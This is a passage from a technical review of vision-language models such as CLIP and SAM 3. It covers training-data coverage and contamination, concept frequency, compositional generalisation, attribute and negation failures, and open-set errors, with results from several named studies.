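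Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13.0 on SA-Co/Gold, well below OWLv2's 24.6, mainly because it often misjudged whether the object was present. Its broader knowledge helped in less familiar fields. On medical and microscope images, its pmF1 was 10.7, while the specialised detectors all scored below 1. SAM 3 scored 55.4, but it had trained on images from the same collections. On RF100-VL, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AP of 11.6, and adding ten examples to its prompt lowered this to 9.8. Both Gemini models date from 2025, so newer general models may do better.

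Carion and colleagues combine the two kinds of system in SAM 3 Agent. A multimodal model turns a complicated request into noun phrases, sends them to SAM 3, inspects the resulting masks and tries other phrases if necessary. On ReasonSeg, a test whose requests require some reasoning, the combination with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.0, compared with 61.3 for the best earlier system, although neither model had trained on that kind of task. The multimodal model writes the query set, so an object still gets no outline if none of the model's phrases covers it.

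## How much of the generalisation comes from the training data

Most "novel" categories in open-vocabulary tests are novel only in that the model had no training labels for them, as with food for SAM 3. The model has usually learned from captioned pictures of them. A detector that draws a box around a dog without having trained on dog boxes is using what it learned from captions. Its score doesn't measure how well it would detect an animal that rarely appears in those captions.

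Radford and colleagues write that CLIP relies on the assumption that a large and varied enough training set will contain something similar to every test. They call this assumption naive, and it failed even for pictures of handwritten digits. It is still understandable given the scale of training, in which CLIP processed 12.8 billion images, counting repeats. With that much data, the training set may have included the test pictures themselves or many other pictures of the same things.

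### Copies of the test pictures

Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies of images from 35 test datasets. They found no copies for nine of the datasets, and the median overlap was 2.2%. The highest was 21.5%, for a test of guessing the country where a photo was taken. The copies rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and never by more than 0.6.

A small overlap between the training and test sets can't raise a model's measured accuracy much. Suppose 2.2% of the test pictures are copies of training pictures, and a model gets 70% of the others right. Even if it had memorised every copy, its overall accuracy would be 0.978 × 70 + 0.022 × 100 = 70.7%, a gain of less than one point.

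Other searches for copies have had similar results. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) removed just under 50,000 copies and near-copies of test pictures from a training set of 300 million, and accuracy hardly changed. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) found 15 copies among 25,417 test pictures. Removing them changed the average score for matching pictures with captions by at most 0.02 points.

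*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) objects that CLIP's analysis treats the copied pictures as typical of the whole test set. If the copies were harder than the rest, comparing the two groups could hide the effect of memorising them. The paper's own comparison, which used only a small part of CLIP's training data, suggests that CLIP does well on unusual photographs partly because its training set has similar ones.

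Even a perfect search for copied test images cannot show whether a model was trained on other images of the same category. If a training set held a million photos of deer, none of them from the test set, the search would find no overlap. *Learning Clustering-Based Prototypes for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Qu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) overlooks this. It tests whether models recognise pairs of an attribute and an object that were missing from the labelled training data, such as "broken cord". It infers from the low rate of test images copied in CLIP's training data that CLIP was trained on very few of the "unseen" pairs. But that data could have included thousands of other pictures of broken cords from the web.

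*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) found the same kind of overlap in medical images. It used an automatic search to flag test images that closely resembled ones in a large medical collection. People inspected 20 of the flagged images and found at most one exact copy. The other 19 showed the same view of a different patient, such as a chest X-ray from the front. The models did not do consistently better on the flagged images. Such a test can fairly measure how well a model reads a new patient's X-ray, but not how well it handles an unfamiliar kind of scan.

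### Counting concepts

To find out how much a model depends on coverage, researchers have to count how often each concept occurs in its training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted 4,029 concepts in five collections of between 3 million and 400 million image-text pairs. The concepts came from 27 tests and included the category names in ImageNet and the nouns in COCO's captions. The researchers then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text.

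They counted in three steps:

1. They reduced the words in each caption to their basic forms, so that "dogs" counts as "dog", and indexed them. For a name of several words, a caption had to contain all of them.
2. They ran RAM++, a model that tags pictures, over every training image to check which concepts were visible. It worked from descriptions that GPT-4 had written for each concept. They accepted a tag only if RAM++ gave it a probability above 0.7, preferring to miss some pictures over counting wrong ones.
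3. They counted a pair only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the picture.

The last step was needed because captions often have little to do with their pictures. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million picture-caption pairs from the web, the picture and caption shared no concept in 5% of pairs. In YFCC-15M, whose captions include Flickr titles, the figure was 36%. When the researchers checked 200 pairs from each collection by hand, they judged 7% and 40.5% to be mismatched, respectively.

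The counts were extremely uneven, and more than two-thirds of the concepts hardly occurred relative to the size of the collections. The same concepts tended to be rare in all of them, with correlations between collections of 0.63 to 0.97 (1 would be perfect agreement). Another web crawl will therefore mostly add examples of concepts that are already common. Udandarao and colleagues warn that models will predictably do worse for communities with little presence online.

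### A similar gain for each tenfold increase

The CLIP models recognised frequent concepts better, and the relation was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. With f for the number of pairs that show a concept, it is:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log10(f)

The constant b is the number of percentage points gained each time f grows tenfold. As an illustration, take a = 20 and b = 10. A concept with 100 pairs then has an accuracy of 40%, one with 1,000 has 50%, and one with 10,000 has 60%. To get from 40% to 50% takes 900 more pairs, and the next ten points take another 9,000. This is the "exponential data" of the paper's title. (The formula can only hold over a limited range, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.)

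The measured averages follow this pattern roughly. All four models below have the same type of image encoder, and the columns group concepts by how often they occurred in each model's own training data:

| Training data | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million pairs) | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M (12 million) | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
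| YFCC-15M (15 million) | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

From the 1–10 column to the last one, a tenfold increase is worth about 10 points with CC-12M and 6 with LAION-400M.

The pattern also held for finding images from captions, for several ways of wording the prompts, and for two variants of CLIP's training method. It appeared whether the researchers counted occurrences in captions alone or in images alone. It was weaker for models that generate images, and existing human ratings didn't follow it consistently. It did appear when six volunteers judged generated portraits of 360 people.

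The plots show averages over groups of concepts, and individual concepts vary much more. In the two smaller collections, accuracy dropped for some of the most frequent concepts. Udandarao and colleagues suggest that very common words are often ambiguous, like "watch" and "fly", or very broad, like "dog" in a test that also lists particular breeds.

A more basic objection is that the study compares different concepts with each other rather than adding pictures of a single concept. Rare concepts may also be inherently harder to recognise. Many are bird species or aircraft types that even people confuse, and a model might struggle with them however many pictures it had.

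The table also shows that accuracy depends on more than a concept's own count. The LAION-400M model recognised concepts with at most ten matching pairs more accurately than the CC-3M model recognised concepts with thousands. Its other 400 million pairs must have helped, perhaps by teaching it about similar animals and the words that make up a rare name. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that such results do not amount to zero-shot generalisation. That seems too strong for the largest collection, where the models evidently transferred a good deal from related concepts.

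### Removing similar pictures

A frequent concept is also more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, and this resemblance might explain the whole relation between frequency and performance. To check, Udandarao and colleagues took a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, containing 200 million pairs, and removed the 50 million whose pictures were most similar to the test pictures. They then tested a CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million.

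Accuracy fell substantially, so similar pictures do help. But accuracy still rose with concept frequency along a nearly straight line. The control is weaker for the other 16 classification tests because, according to the paper's appendix, the search for similar pictures used only ImageNet's validation pictures. Many pictures resembling those tests may have stayed in the training data.

The relation also held in a second control, where the training data was 30 million artificial images with artificial captions and a different mix of concepts.

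### Concepts with a count of zero

The main plots leave out concepts with a count of zero, which are the closest to what people usually mean by "unseen". An appendix reports them separately. Models trained on the small collections did much worse on these concepts than on concepts with one to ten pairs (4.3% against 12.0% for CC-3M in the table above). Models trained on LAION-400M did almost equally well on both groups. The largest got 60.4% right for concepts with a count of zero and 58.9% for those with one to ten.

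One possible reason is that the models generalise to new names from familiar words. Another is that the counts are wrong. One of the tests includes the category "1993 Volvo 240 Sedan", and a clear photo captioned "my old Volvo 240" would not count, because two words are missing. RAM++ will also have missed some pictures because of its high cut-off. Many concepts with a count of zero probably do occur in a collection of 400 million pairs. We therefore can't use the 60.4% to judge how well a model recognises something truly absent from pre-training.

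### The rare end of the web

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts in LAION-400M, including eggnog, the worm snake and the Airbus A310. They named it *Let It Wag!*, after the long tail of rare concepts. Its 130,000 pictures come from Flickr and two search engines. They used only pictures from after January 2023, to reduce overlap with existing training sets, and checked the labels by hand.

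All 40 CLIP-type models tested did worse on *Let It Wag!*, a test set of rare concepts, than on ImageNet. The paper's text describes the drop as up to 20 points, but its full results show larger ones. OpenAI's best CLIP model in the comparison fell 30 points, from 75.5% on ImageNet to 45.3% on *Let It Wag!*. The best model overall, a much larger one trained on heavily filtered data, fell only from 83.4% to 71.9%. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on *Let It Wag!*, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet accuracy rose.

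A comparison of models with the same type of image encoder, ViT-L/14, gives some idea of what helped:

| Training data | Image-text pairs | ImageNet | *Let It Wag!* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 400 million | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 72.7% | 46.6% |
| MetaCLIP | 400 million | 76.2% | 52.8% |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 75.3% | 51.0% |
| DataComp | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 63.0% |

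Moving from LAION-400M to the five times larger LAION-2B added 4.4 points on rare concepts. That is close to the 4 points expected from a gain of 6 points per tenfold increase in data, although a single comparison could agree by chance. MetaCLIP's balancing of search terms added more with no increase in size, and DataComp's filtered collection did better still with fewer pairs than LAION-2B. Data selection evidently matters as much as quantity. The models may also have trained for different lengths of time, so the table can't separate all the causes.

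The gap between the two tests reflects both how rare the categories are and how hard they are to tell apart. *Let It Wag!* is full of finches, warblers and near-identical airliners, while ImageNet also has easy categories.

### Retests and attempts to fill the gaps

The 2024 study's analysis of recognition covers CLIP models trained on at most 400 million pairs. *Let It Wag!* scores for newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 are hard to find, so it isn't clear how much a tenfold increase helps them.

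The relation reappears in newly trained models. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 25 groups by how often they occur in LAION-400M's captions, and accuracy again rose with frequency. The researchers then trained a model using pictures of rare concepts more often. With half as many training samples, it beat the standard version on rare categories and was almost as accurate on common ones. This is better evidence of cause than the original comparison because the researchers changed the frequency of rare concepts in training. But these were fairly small CLIP-type models, and LAION-400M dates from 2021.

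*Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) collected 33 million images for chosen entities. A small CLIP model trained on them scored 61.5% on ImageNet, close to the 63.4% scored by OpenAI's model of the same type, which was trained on 400 million images. On a test with 10,000 species, it scored 26.1%, compared with 7.4% for OpenAI's. So targeted collection can make up for a much smaller dataset. But someone has to know in advance which concepts will matter, and even then the model got nearly three-quarters of the species pictures wrong.

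### New combinations of known concepts

No training set can cover every combination of concepts. 20,000 concepts form about 200 million pairs, and far more groups of three. A model would need far less data if it could recognise a deer on a sofa because it knows deer and sofas. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. Three studies from 2025 tested it in CLIP and came to different conclusions.

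**Objects in a new style.** Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, asked whether a model that knows photos of cats and dogs and sketches of cats can recognise a sketch of a dog. They trained their own small CLIP models, which let them decide exactly which combinations the models encountered. Their training pictures were mostly photographs, to which they added other styles such as clip art, paintings and sketches. The test always used the same held-out categories in one style. These are the results for sketches:

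| Training pictures | Accuracy on the held-out sketches |
|---|---|
| photographs | 19.5% |
| photographs, sketches of other categories | 19.2% |
| photographs, four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| photographs, four other styles, sketches of other categories | 28.1% |
| the same, plus sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

Training on more varied styles helped a lot, even when none of them were sketches. But adding sketches of other categories made the results slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to label any sketch as one of the categories sketched in the training data. Those categories were on the answer list, so this shortcut would produce wrong answers. Early zero-shot models had a similar bias towards familiar categories. When the researchers instead used sketches of categories that weren't on the list, accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1%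 when the rest of the training data was photographs alone, and from 28.1% to 36.9% when it included the other styles.

Even then, the models scored well below 44.3%. They did badly on very rough drawings, made in a few strokes, whatever the training mix. The general pattern held with other training collections, other image encoders and SigLIP's loss, though all the models were far smaller than commercial ones. So when someone adapts a model to a new kind of image, such as thermal pictures, adding examples of only some categories can make the model worse at the rest.

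Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic result in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They tested existing CLIP models on two standard collections of captioned photographs, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K. Using the counting method of Udandarao and colleagues, they selected examples whose objects all occurred in the training data, but never all in the same image-text pair. The models had to find the right picture for a caption, or the right caption for a picture, among their top ten results.

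When searching for pictures, the models did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. When searching for captions, they did slightly worse. Success on the new combinations depended on how often the individual objects occurred, which the researchers summarised with a geometric mean. For two objects:

f(average) = √( f(1) · f(2) )

If "dog" occurs 100,000 times and "ocarina" 10 times, the geometric mean is 1,000, whereas the ordinary average is about 50,000. One rare object therefore lowers the geometric mean sharply. Because the geometric mean predicted the results well, Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that rare objects are the bottleneck and that CLIP learns to recognise each object independently of the objects that appear with it.

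The test for whether a combination was new was loose. A photo of a man, a dog, a bench and an umbrella counts as new if no training pair contained all four, even if thousands showed a dog beside a bench. By this standard, 89% to 98% of the examples in the caption search were new, largely because photos contain background objects that captions leave out. The top-ten measure is also lenient. If only a few of the test pictures contain an umbrella, a model can get the right one into its top ten by recognising the umbrella alone.

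**Common objects in unusual company.** Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how often two words occur together in captions, compared with what their separate frequencies would lead one to expect. The measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), where p is the share of captions that contain the word or words:

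PMI(x, y) = log( p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) )

For example, suppose that among a million captions, 1,000 mention deer, 10,000 mention forests and 10,000 mention sofas. If the words occurred independently, about 10 captions would mention both deer and forests, and about 10 would mention both deer and sofas. If 500 captions actually mention deer and forests, the PMI is log 50 = 3.9. If only one mentions deer and sofas, the PMI is log 0.1 = −2.3. Forests and sofas are mentioned equally often, so the PMIs differ only because forests are mentioned with deer more often than sofas are.

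Qu and Xie chose 200,000 pairs of words from LAION-400M, each made up of an ImageNet category and some other object. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator drew it. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was then tested on naming the ImageNet category. Its accuracy rose with the average pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the words in the caption (r = 0.99), and was 18 points higher for the top 5% of images by PMI than for the bottom 5%. When they used the PMI of only the two chosen objects, the correlation was 0.97 and the gap was 14 points.

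The gap of 18 points is a better guide to the size of the effect than the correlation of 0.99. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a correlation that high can only describe averages over groups of images. It doesn't mean that PMI determines almost every answer.

An image generator has probably also learned from few pictures of unusual pairs and may draw them badly. Qu and Xie found the generated images realistic, and repeated the test with real ImageNet photographs, pasting a small picture of another object into each. The correlation was weaker at 0.75, but the gap between usual and unusual companions was still 10 points. Further training on pasted pictures reduced this gap to 1 point, but made almost no difference on the generated images. Larger CLIP models helped only a little, with a gap of 13.4 points for the largest and 14.8 for the smallest. The effect also appeared in LLaVA, which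 uses a CLIP encoder to answer questions about images. It tended to answer "yes" when the things in a question often occur together, whether or not that was correct.

### Whether the three studies conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study varied and how it scored the answers:

| Study | New or unusual combination | Task | What accuracy depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempf and colleagues | a category in a style | choose one name | the mix of styles and categories in training |
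| Wiedemer and colleagues | several objects in one picture | find a match in the top ten | how common each object is |
| Qu and Xie | two objects in one picture | choose one name | how often the objects occur together |

The measurements of Wiedemer and colleagues and of Qu and Xie are compatible. Wiedemer and colleagues compared objects of very different frequencies and did not grade combinations by how unusual they were. Qu and Xie used only words that occur more than 10,000 times and adjusted for each word's frequency, which leaves the effect of how often the words appear together. Accuracy could easily depend on both how common an object is and how often it appears with the other things in the image. A deer on a sofa would then be easier to recognise than an ocarina on a sofa, because deer are more common, but harder than a deer in a forest.

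The interpretations conflict. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP recognises each object independently. If so, a small picture pasted into the corner of a photo shouldn't affect recognition more when it shows an object that rarely appears with the one to be named. Qu and Xie found that it does. Their evidence is stronger on this point because they changed the pasted object while keeping the category to be named the same. A lenient search task could easily miss an effect of that size.

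A later study puts both kinds of frequency into one calculation. Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, examined a model that matches short kitchen videos, filmed from the cook's point of view, with descriptions such as "cut onion". They estimated how much its search results depended on the frequency of the verb, of the noun and of the pair in the model's training data:

score ≈ α + β₁ · log10(1 + f(pair)) + β₂ · log10(1 + f(verb)) + β₃ · log10(1 + f(noun))

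More frequent verb-noun pairs had better search results, even after accounting for how common the verb and the noun were. Results were also better for pairs that had occurred in training than for new pairs of familiar words. This supports Qu and Xie's finding in a different setting, although only one model was tested and only 713 of the 9,668 test queries involved new pairs of familiar words.

Guo and Wray then tested whether better search results meant the model understood the action better. They compared its score for the right description ("cut onion") with its score for one that had the wrong noun ("cut tomato") or the wrong verb ("wash onion"). For frequent verb-noun pairs, the model separated the right noun from the wrong one more clearly, but the verbs slightly less clearly. Adjusting the scores for how often each pair had occurred in training also improved the search results, without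 any change to the model itself. The model's ability to tell the right verb or noun from the wrong one stayed about the same. A model can therefore get better at finding familiar combinations without getting better at telling which action goes with which object.

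## Attributes, relations and negation

Users who can type free text will soon go beyond category names to specify attributes ("a transparent door"), relations ("the cup on the left") and the absence of something ("a person without a helmet"). Models trained to match images with captions often treat such phrases as little more than lists of nouns.

### Why the nouns are enough

In CLIP's training, a photo of a horse eating grass might share a batch with captions about a wedding, a bicycle and a bowl of soup. The words "horse" and "grass" are enough to find the right caption, so the model gains nothing by representing which one is eating the other.

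Suppose a text encoder ignores word order and gives "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" the same embedding. The second caption almost never appears in a random batch, so the loss can still get close to zero. If someone adds the swapped caption to the batch for a photo of a horse eating grass, both captions get the same score. Softmax can then give the right one a probability of at most 50%, so the loss for that photo can't fall below −log 0.5 = 0.69. Training pushes the encoder to use word order only when the batch includes such swapped captions.

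Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues proposed this explanation in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022). (A bag of words records which words a text contains but not their order.) To test whether matching captions to photos requires word order, they shuffled the words in the captions of two standard photo collections, producing phrases like "eating the grass horse the". Most models matched the shuffled captions to their photos almost as accurately as before. Cutting the photos into nine pieces and rearranging them also had little effect. The usual tests therefore couldn't reveal the weakness. The experiment shows that a model can match captions without using word order, but the link to training remains a hypothesis.

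### The same words for two pictures

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, built a test in which nouns alone can't help. Each of its 400 examples has two photos and two captions, and both captions use the same words in a different order. These similarities for one of the examples are invented:

| | "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" |
|---|---|---|
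| photo of plants around a bulb | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| photo of plants inside a bulb | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The text score measures whether the model matches each photo to its own caption, which it does here. The image score measures whether it matches each caption to its own photo. Here it fails, because the second caption scores higher with the wrong photo (0.29) than with the right one (0.27). The group score requires both to be right. Random guessing gives 25% on the text and image scores and 16.7% on the group score, because both correct pairs must score higher than both wrong ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings of the four scores.

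| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| VinVL, the best model by group score | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

None of the models beat guessing on the image or group score. The invented example suggests why they could do worse than guessing. If the two captions have nearly the same embedding, the model tends to pick the same photo for both.

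Some of the examples test more than word order. One caption, "it starts with Z and ends with A", describes a zebra. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual wording.

The 2022 results are also out of date for large general models. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 surpassed human performance on Winoground with the help of a new matching method, and argues for scoring each group of images and captions as a whole. Under that scoring, a model only has to choose the better overall pairing, so the lightbulb example would count as correct because 0.30 + 0.27 is more than 0.29 + 0.26. Guessing would succeed half the time. The comparison with people is therefore uneven, especially because the human raters in 2022 judged one photo and one caption at a time.

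### Captions that give themselves away

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger test, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 cases. In the relation part, the model chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In the attribute part, the wrong caption swaps two adjectives, so a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. CLIP got 63% of the relations and 62% of the attributes right, where guessing gives 50%. Another model, BLIP, got 88% of the attributes right but gave the caption "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

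A person could answer most of these questions without looking at the photo, because the wrong caption describes something implausible, such as grass eating a horse. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that text-only models could too. It tested two, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks its grammar. On 9 of 10 existing tasks of this kind, a text-only model beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

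Because of this flaw, a high score on ARO is weak evidence that a model relates the words to the picture. A low score still counts against a model, as it does for CLIP, which did poorly even with a shortcut available. Winoground doesn't have this flaw, because each caption is right for only one of the two photos. A model that ignores the photos picks the same caption both times and fails.

SugarCrepe removes the clues in three steps:

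1. ChatGPT writes wrong captions that are fluent and plausible, such as "a man standing in front of a laptop" for a man who is sitting.
2. People discard any that happen to fit the photo.
3. The researchers compare how the two text-only models score the right and wrong captions. They then drop examples until each model prefers the wrong caption as often as the right one.

The text-only models now score about 50%. These are the best results among the 17 CLIP models, which also have to choose between two captions:

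| What differs in the wrong caption | Best CLIP model | People |
|---|---|---|
| a different object | 96.9% | 100% |
| a different attribute | 88.1% | 99% |
| a different relation | 74.8% | 97% |
| two objects swapped | 67.5% | 99% |
| two attributes swapped | 74.9% | 100% |

After the correction, the models are good at detecting a wrong object but much worse at detecting who does what to whom, as expected from the argument about nouns.

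### Training on swapped captions

If random wrong captions are too easy, training can include harder ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, adding a copy of each caption with words swapped and some photos that closely resemble those in the batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on ARO's relations test, compared with 63% for CLIP, and 71% on its attributes test, compared with 62%. When the task was to pick the correct COCO caption from five versions with different word orders, NegCLIP scored 86% and CLIP 46%. NegCLIP performed only slightly worse than CLIP on ordinary classification and search.

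Hsieh and colleagues found that much of this gain came from the flaw in the tests. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with and without swapped captions. On a test built in the older style, the swapped captions raised the score for spotting swaps from 68.8% to 94.5%. On SugarCrepe's swaps, where people scored 99.5%, the score rose only from 70.8% to 76.2%, so the model had probably learned to recognise odd sentences.

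Without any fine-tuning, CLIP scored 63.3% on SugarCrepe's swaps. Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO's captions added 7.6 points, more than the 5.4 points from the swapped captions. This gives some support to using denser captions, because COCO's captions describe the scene more carefully than most web text does. However, SugarCrepe also uses COCO's photos, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the dataset. Longer captions also leave the shortcut in place, because they usually contain more nouns, which makes the photo even easier to identify from nouns alone.

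### Colour, material and transparency

Detectors have similar trouble with attributes. Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues (2023), in *The devil is in the fine-grained details*, gave each detector one correct description of an object, such as "a light grey stone bench", and five wrong ones. In the trivial version, the wrong descriptions came from other objects. In the hard version, they differed from the correct one in a single attribute. If the detector's most confident label for the object was wrong, it got no credit for a well-placed box. The table also shows each detector's average precision on the rare categories of LVIS:

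| Detector | Trivial | Hard | LVIS, rare categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detic | 69.7 | 11.5 | 39.9 |
| OWLv2, large version | 63.2 | 25.4 | 34.9 |
| Grounding DINO | 62.7 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| ViLD | 56.6 | 22.1 | 16.8 |

Detic scored highest of the eight detectors on the trivial test and on LVIS, but lowest on the hard test. The researchers attribute this to its training on a large number of images with category labels. Because a grey bench and a brown bench are both labelled "bench", such training helps a model name categories but does not teach it to tell the two apart. ViLD, which copies CLIP's embeddings, did much better on the hard test despite a low LVIS score. A good result on novel categories therefore does not predict how well a detector will handle a description such as "the grey bench".

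Scores also varied by type of attribute. With two wrong descriptions instead of five, the large OWLv2 scored 53.3 on colour, 36.9 on material, 23.3 on pattern and 12.2 on transparency. Captions often mention colour and rarely mention transparency, which may explain the order. A robot that has to find "a transparent door" depends on the attribute with the lowest score.

All of these detectors date from 2023 or earlier. SAM 3's training on hard negatives addresses a related problem, but its main test doesn't isolate attributes in this way.

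### When the model drops "not"

Hsieh and colleagues left negation out of SugarCrepe because it would make the answer too easy to spot. In earlier tests, the caption containing "no" or "not" was the wrong one. A CLIP model fine-tuned on such captions scored 99.5% on a test of this kind, slightly above the human score, but it could have done so by rejecting every caption that contained a negation.

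*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by also including correct captions that contain negations. Its benchmark, NegBench, has 79,000 examples. In one task, the model picks the best of four descriptions of a photo. CLIP got 39% right on photos from COCO, compared with 25% for random guessing. Larger CLIP-type models and SigLIP did no better.

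The failure is much larger on some questions than the average suggests. On another photo collection, CLIP chose the right description 82% of the time when it named something in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it named something absent. A model can do this much worse than guessing if it ignores "not". For a photo with a dog and no cat, the right answer is "This image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong answers is "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" will pick the wrong answer nearly every time, because that sentence mentions a dog and so seems to fit the photo best. Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias.

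They also compared the text embeddings directly. In CLIP, the embeddings of sentences about an object largely overlapped with those of sentences about its absence. An ordinary text-only model separated them, so the limitation isn't inherent in representing sentences as embeddings. ConCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained on negated captions, separated negated sentences from ordinary ones but placed "no dog" and "no cat" in almost the same spot.

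The likely cause is that people seldom write captions about what is missing from a photo. Alhamoud and colleagues used a language model to add absent objects to the captions of about 10 million web images, after a detector had checked that they really were absent. They also made multiple-choice questions for training. These are CLIP's results on COCO, where a search counts as successful if the right photo is among the top five:

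| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary search | Search with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| original web captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| captions that name absent objects | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| the same, plus multiple-choice questions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Fine-tuning on the new captions improved search with negation by 9.8 points, but fine-tuning on the original captions alone improved it by 6.5. Training on the multiple-choice questions made the model better at choosing between descriptions but worse at both kinds of search. Even the best version chose the wrong description nearly half the time.

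*Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the problem comes from how such models define and compare the relation between images and text, and not only from a shortage of data. Other researchers have looked for fixes that need no training, such as *Know-Thy-Not* (2026), a method for models with separate image and text encoders. Negation is evidently still an open problem for this type of model.

### Passing the query to a larger model

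A multimodal language model processes the words of the request together with the picture, so it doesn't have to compress "a person without a helmet" into one embedding first. But it is slower than CLIP, because it has to process the images again for every request, while a CLIP user can compute a million image embeddings once and search them with any new phrase.

Making such a model larger doesn't guarantee that it will interpret "not" correctly. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 7,379 two-choice questions about pictures. The models did substantially worse on the negated questions than on the original versions. As model size increased, performance on negated questions first fell and then rose.

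A newer test is closer to safety inspection. In *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 12,118 real and generated pictures of hazards and asked models to describe what was missing. One picture shows a man without a face shield using an unguarded angle grinder, with no fire extinguisher nearby. They report that current multimodal models struggle with the task, but it is harder than answering a specific request because the model must also work out which missing things matter. A model that fails to mention the face shield could still answer correctly when asked about it.

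Comparable scores for the leading general models of 2026 are hard to find. The evidence against CLIP-type models is strong, but it does not show that the largest current models fail in the same way.

### Searching for a person without a helmet

Suppose a building site uses a CLIP-type model to find "a person without a helmet". Software cuts each worker out of the camera image and compares the crop with the phrase. If the model drops "without", the phrase's similarity to a crop might be roughly the average of the similarities for "person" and "helmet". With invented numbers:

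| Crop | "person" | "helmet" | Whole phrase (average) | "person" minus "helmet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worker with a helmet | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.01 |
| bareheaded worker | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.195 | 0.11 |

With a cut-off of 0.22, the system raises an alarm for the worker wearing a helmet but not for the bareheaded one. Choosing workers at random would work better, because it would find some of those without helmets.

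The last column shows a simple fix, in which the site runs two ordinary queries and subtracts one score from the other. This ranks the bareheaded worker first, but every helmet the model fails to recognise now causes a false alarm. The subtraction also ignores the relation between the person and the helmet. If the bareheaded worker carries a helmet under one arm, the "helmet" score rises and the alarm may not sound. Using the whole camera image instead of separate crops would make this worse, since the alarm could miss a bareheaded worker because another is wearing a helmet.

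The site could instead send each crop to a multimodal model with the question "Is this person wearing a helmet?" and raise an alarm when the answer is "no". The question includes the relation, and ordinary software handles the negation. This setup still needs testing, especially on bareheaded workers, because workers and helmets usually appear together on a building site, and that association could trigger the bias towards "yes" that Qu and Xie found in LLaVA.

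## Objects that are not on the list

In the queries described so far, the right answer was nearly always among the candidates. Outside a test, cameras also record things that nobody thought to list. A model that gives such an object one of the listed names makes an open-set error.

The deer photograph from the earlier example had similarities of 0.31 with "deer", 0.27 with "dog" and 0.22 with "bicycle", and "deer" got a probability of 98.2%. Now suppose the user removes "deer" from the list. The other similarities stay the same, and softmax gives:

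P(dog) = e^27 / (e^27 + e^22) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5)) = 99.3%

The model is now more confident in the wrong answer than it was in the right one, because "dog" leads "bicycle" by 0.05, while "deer" led "dog" by 0.04. Softmax divides 100% among the listed names based only on the differences between their scores. A photograph of a brick wall with a similarity of 0.17 to "dog" and 0.12 to "bicycle" would therefore also be labelled "dog" with 99.3% confidence, even though neither word fits it.

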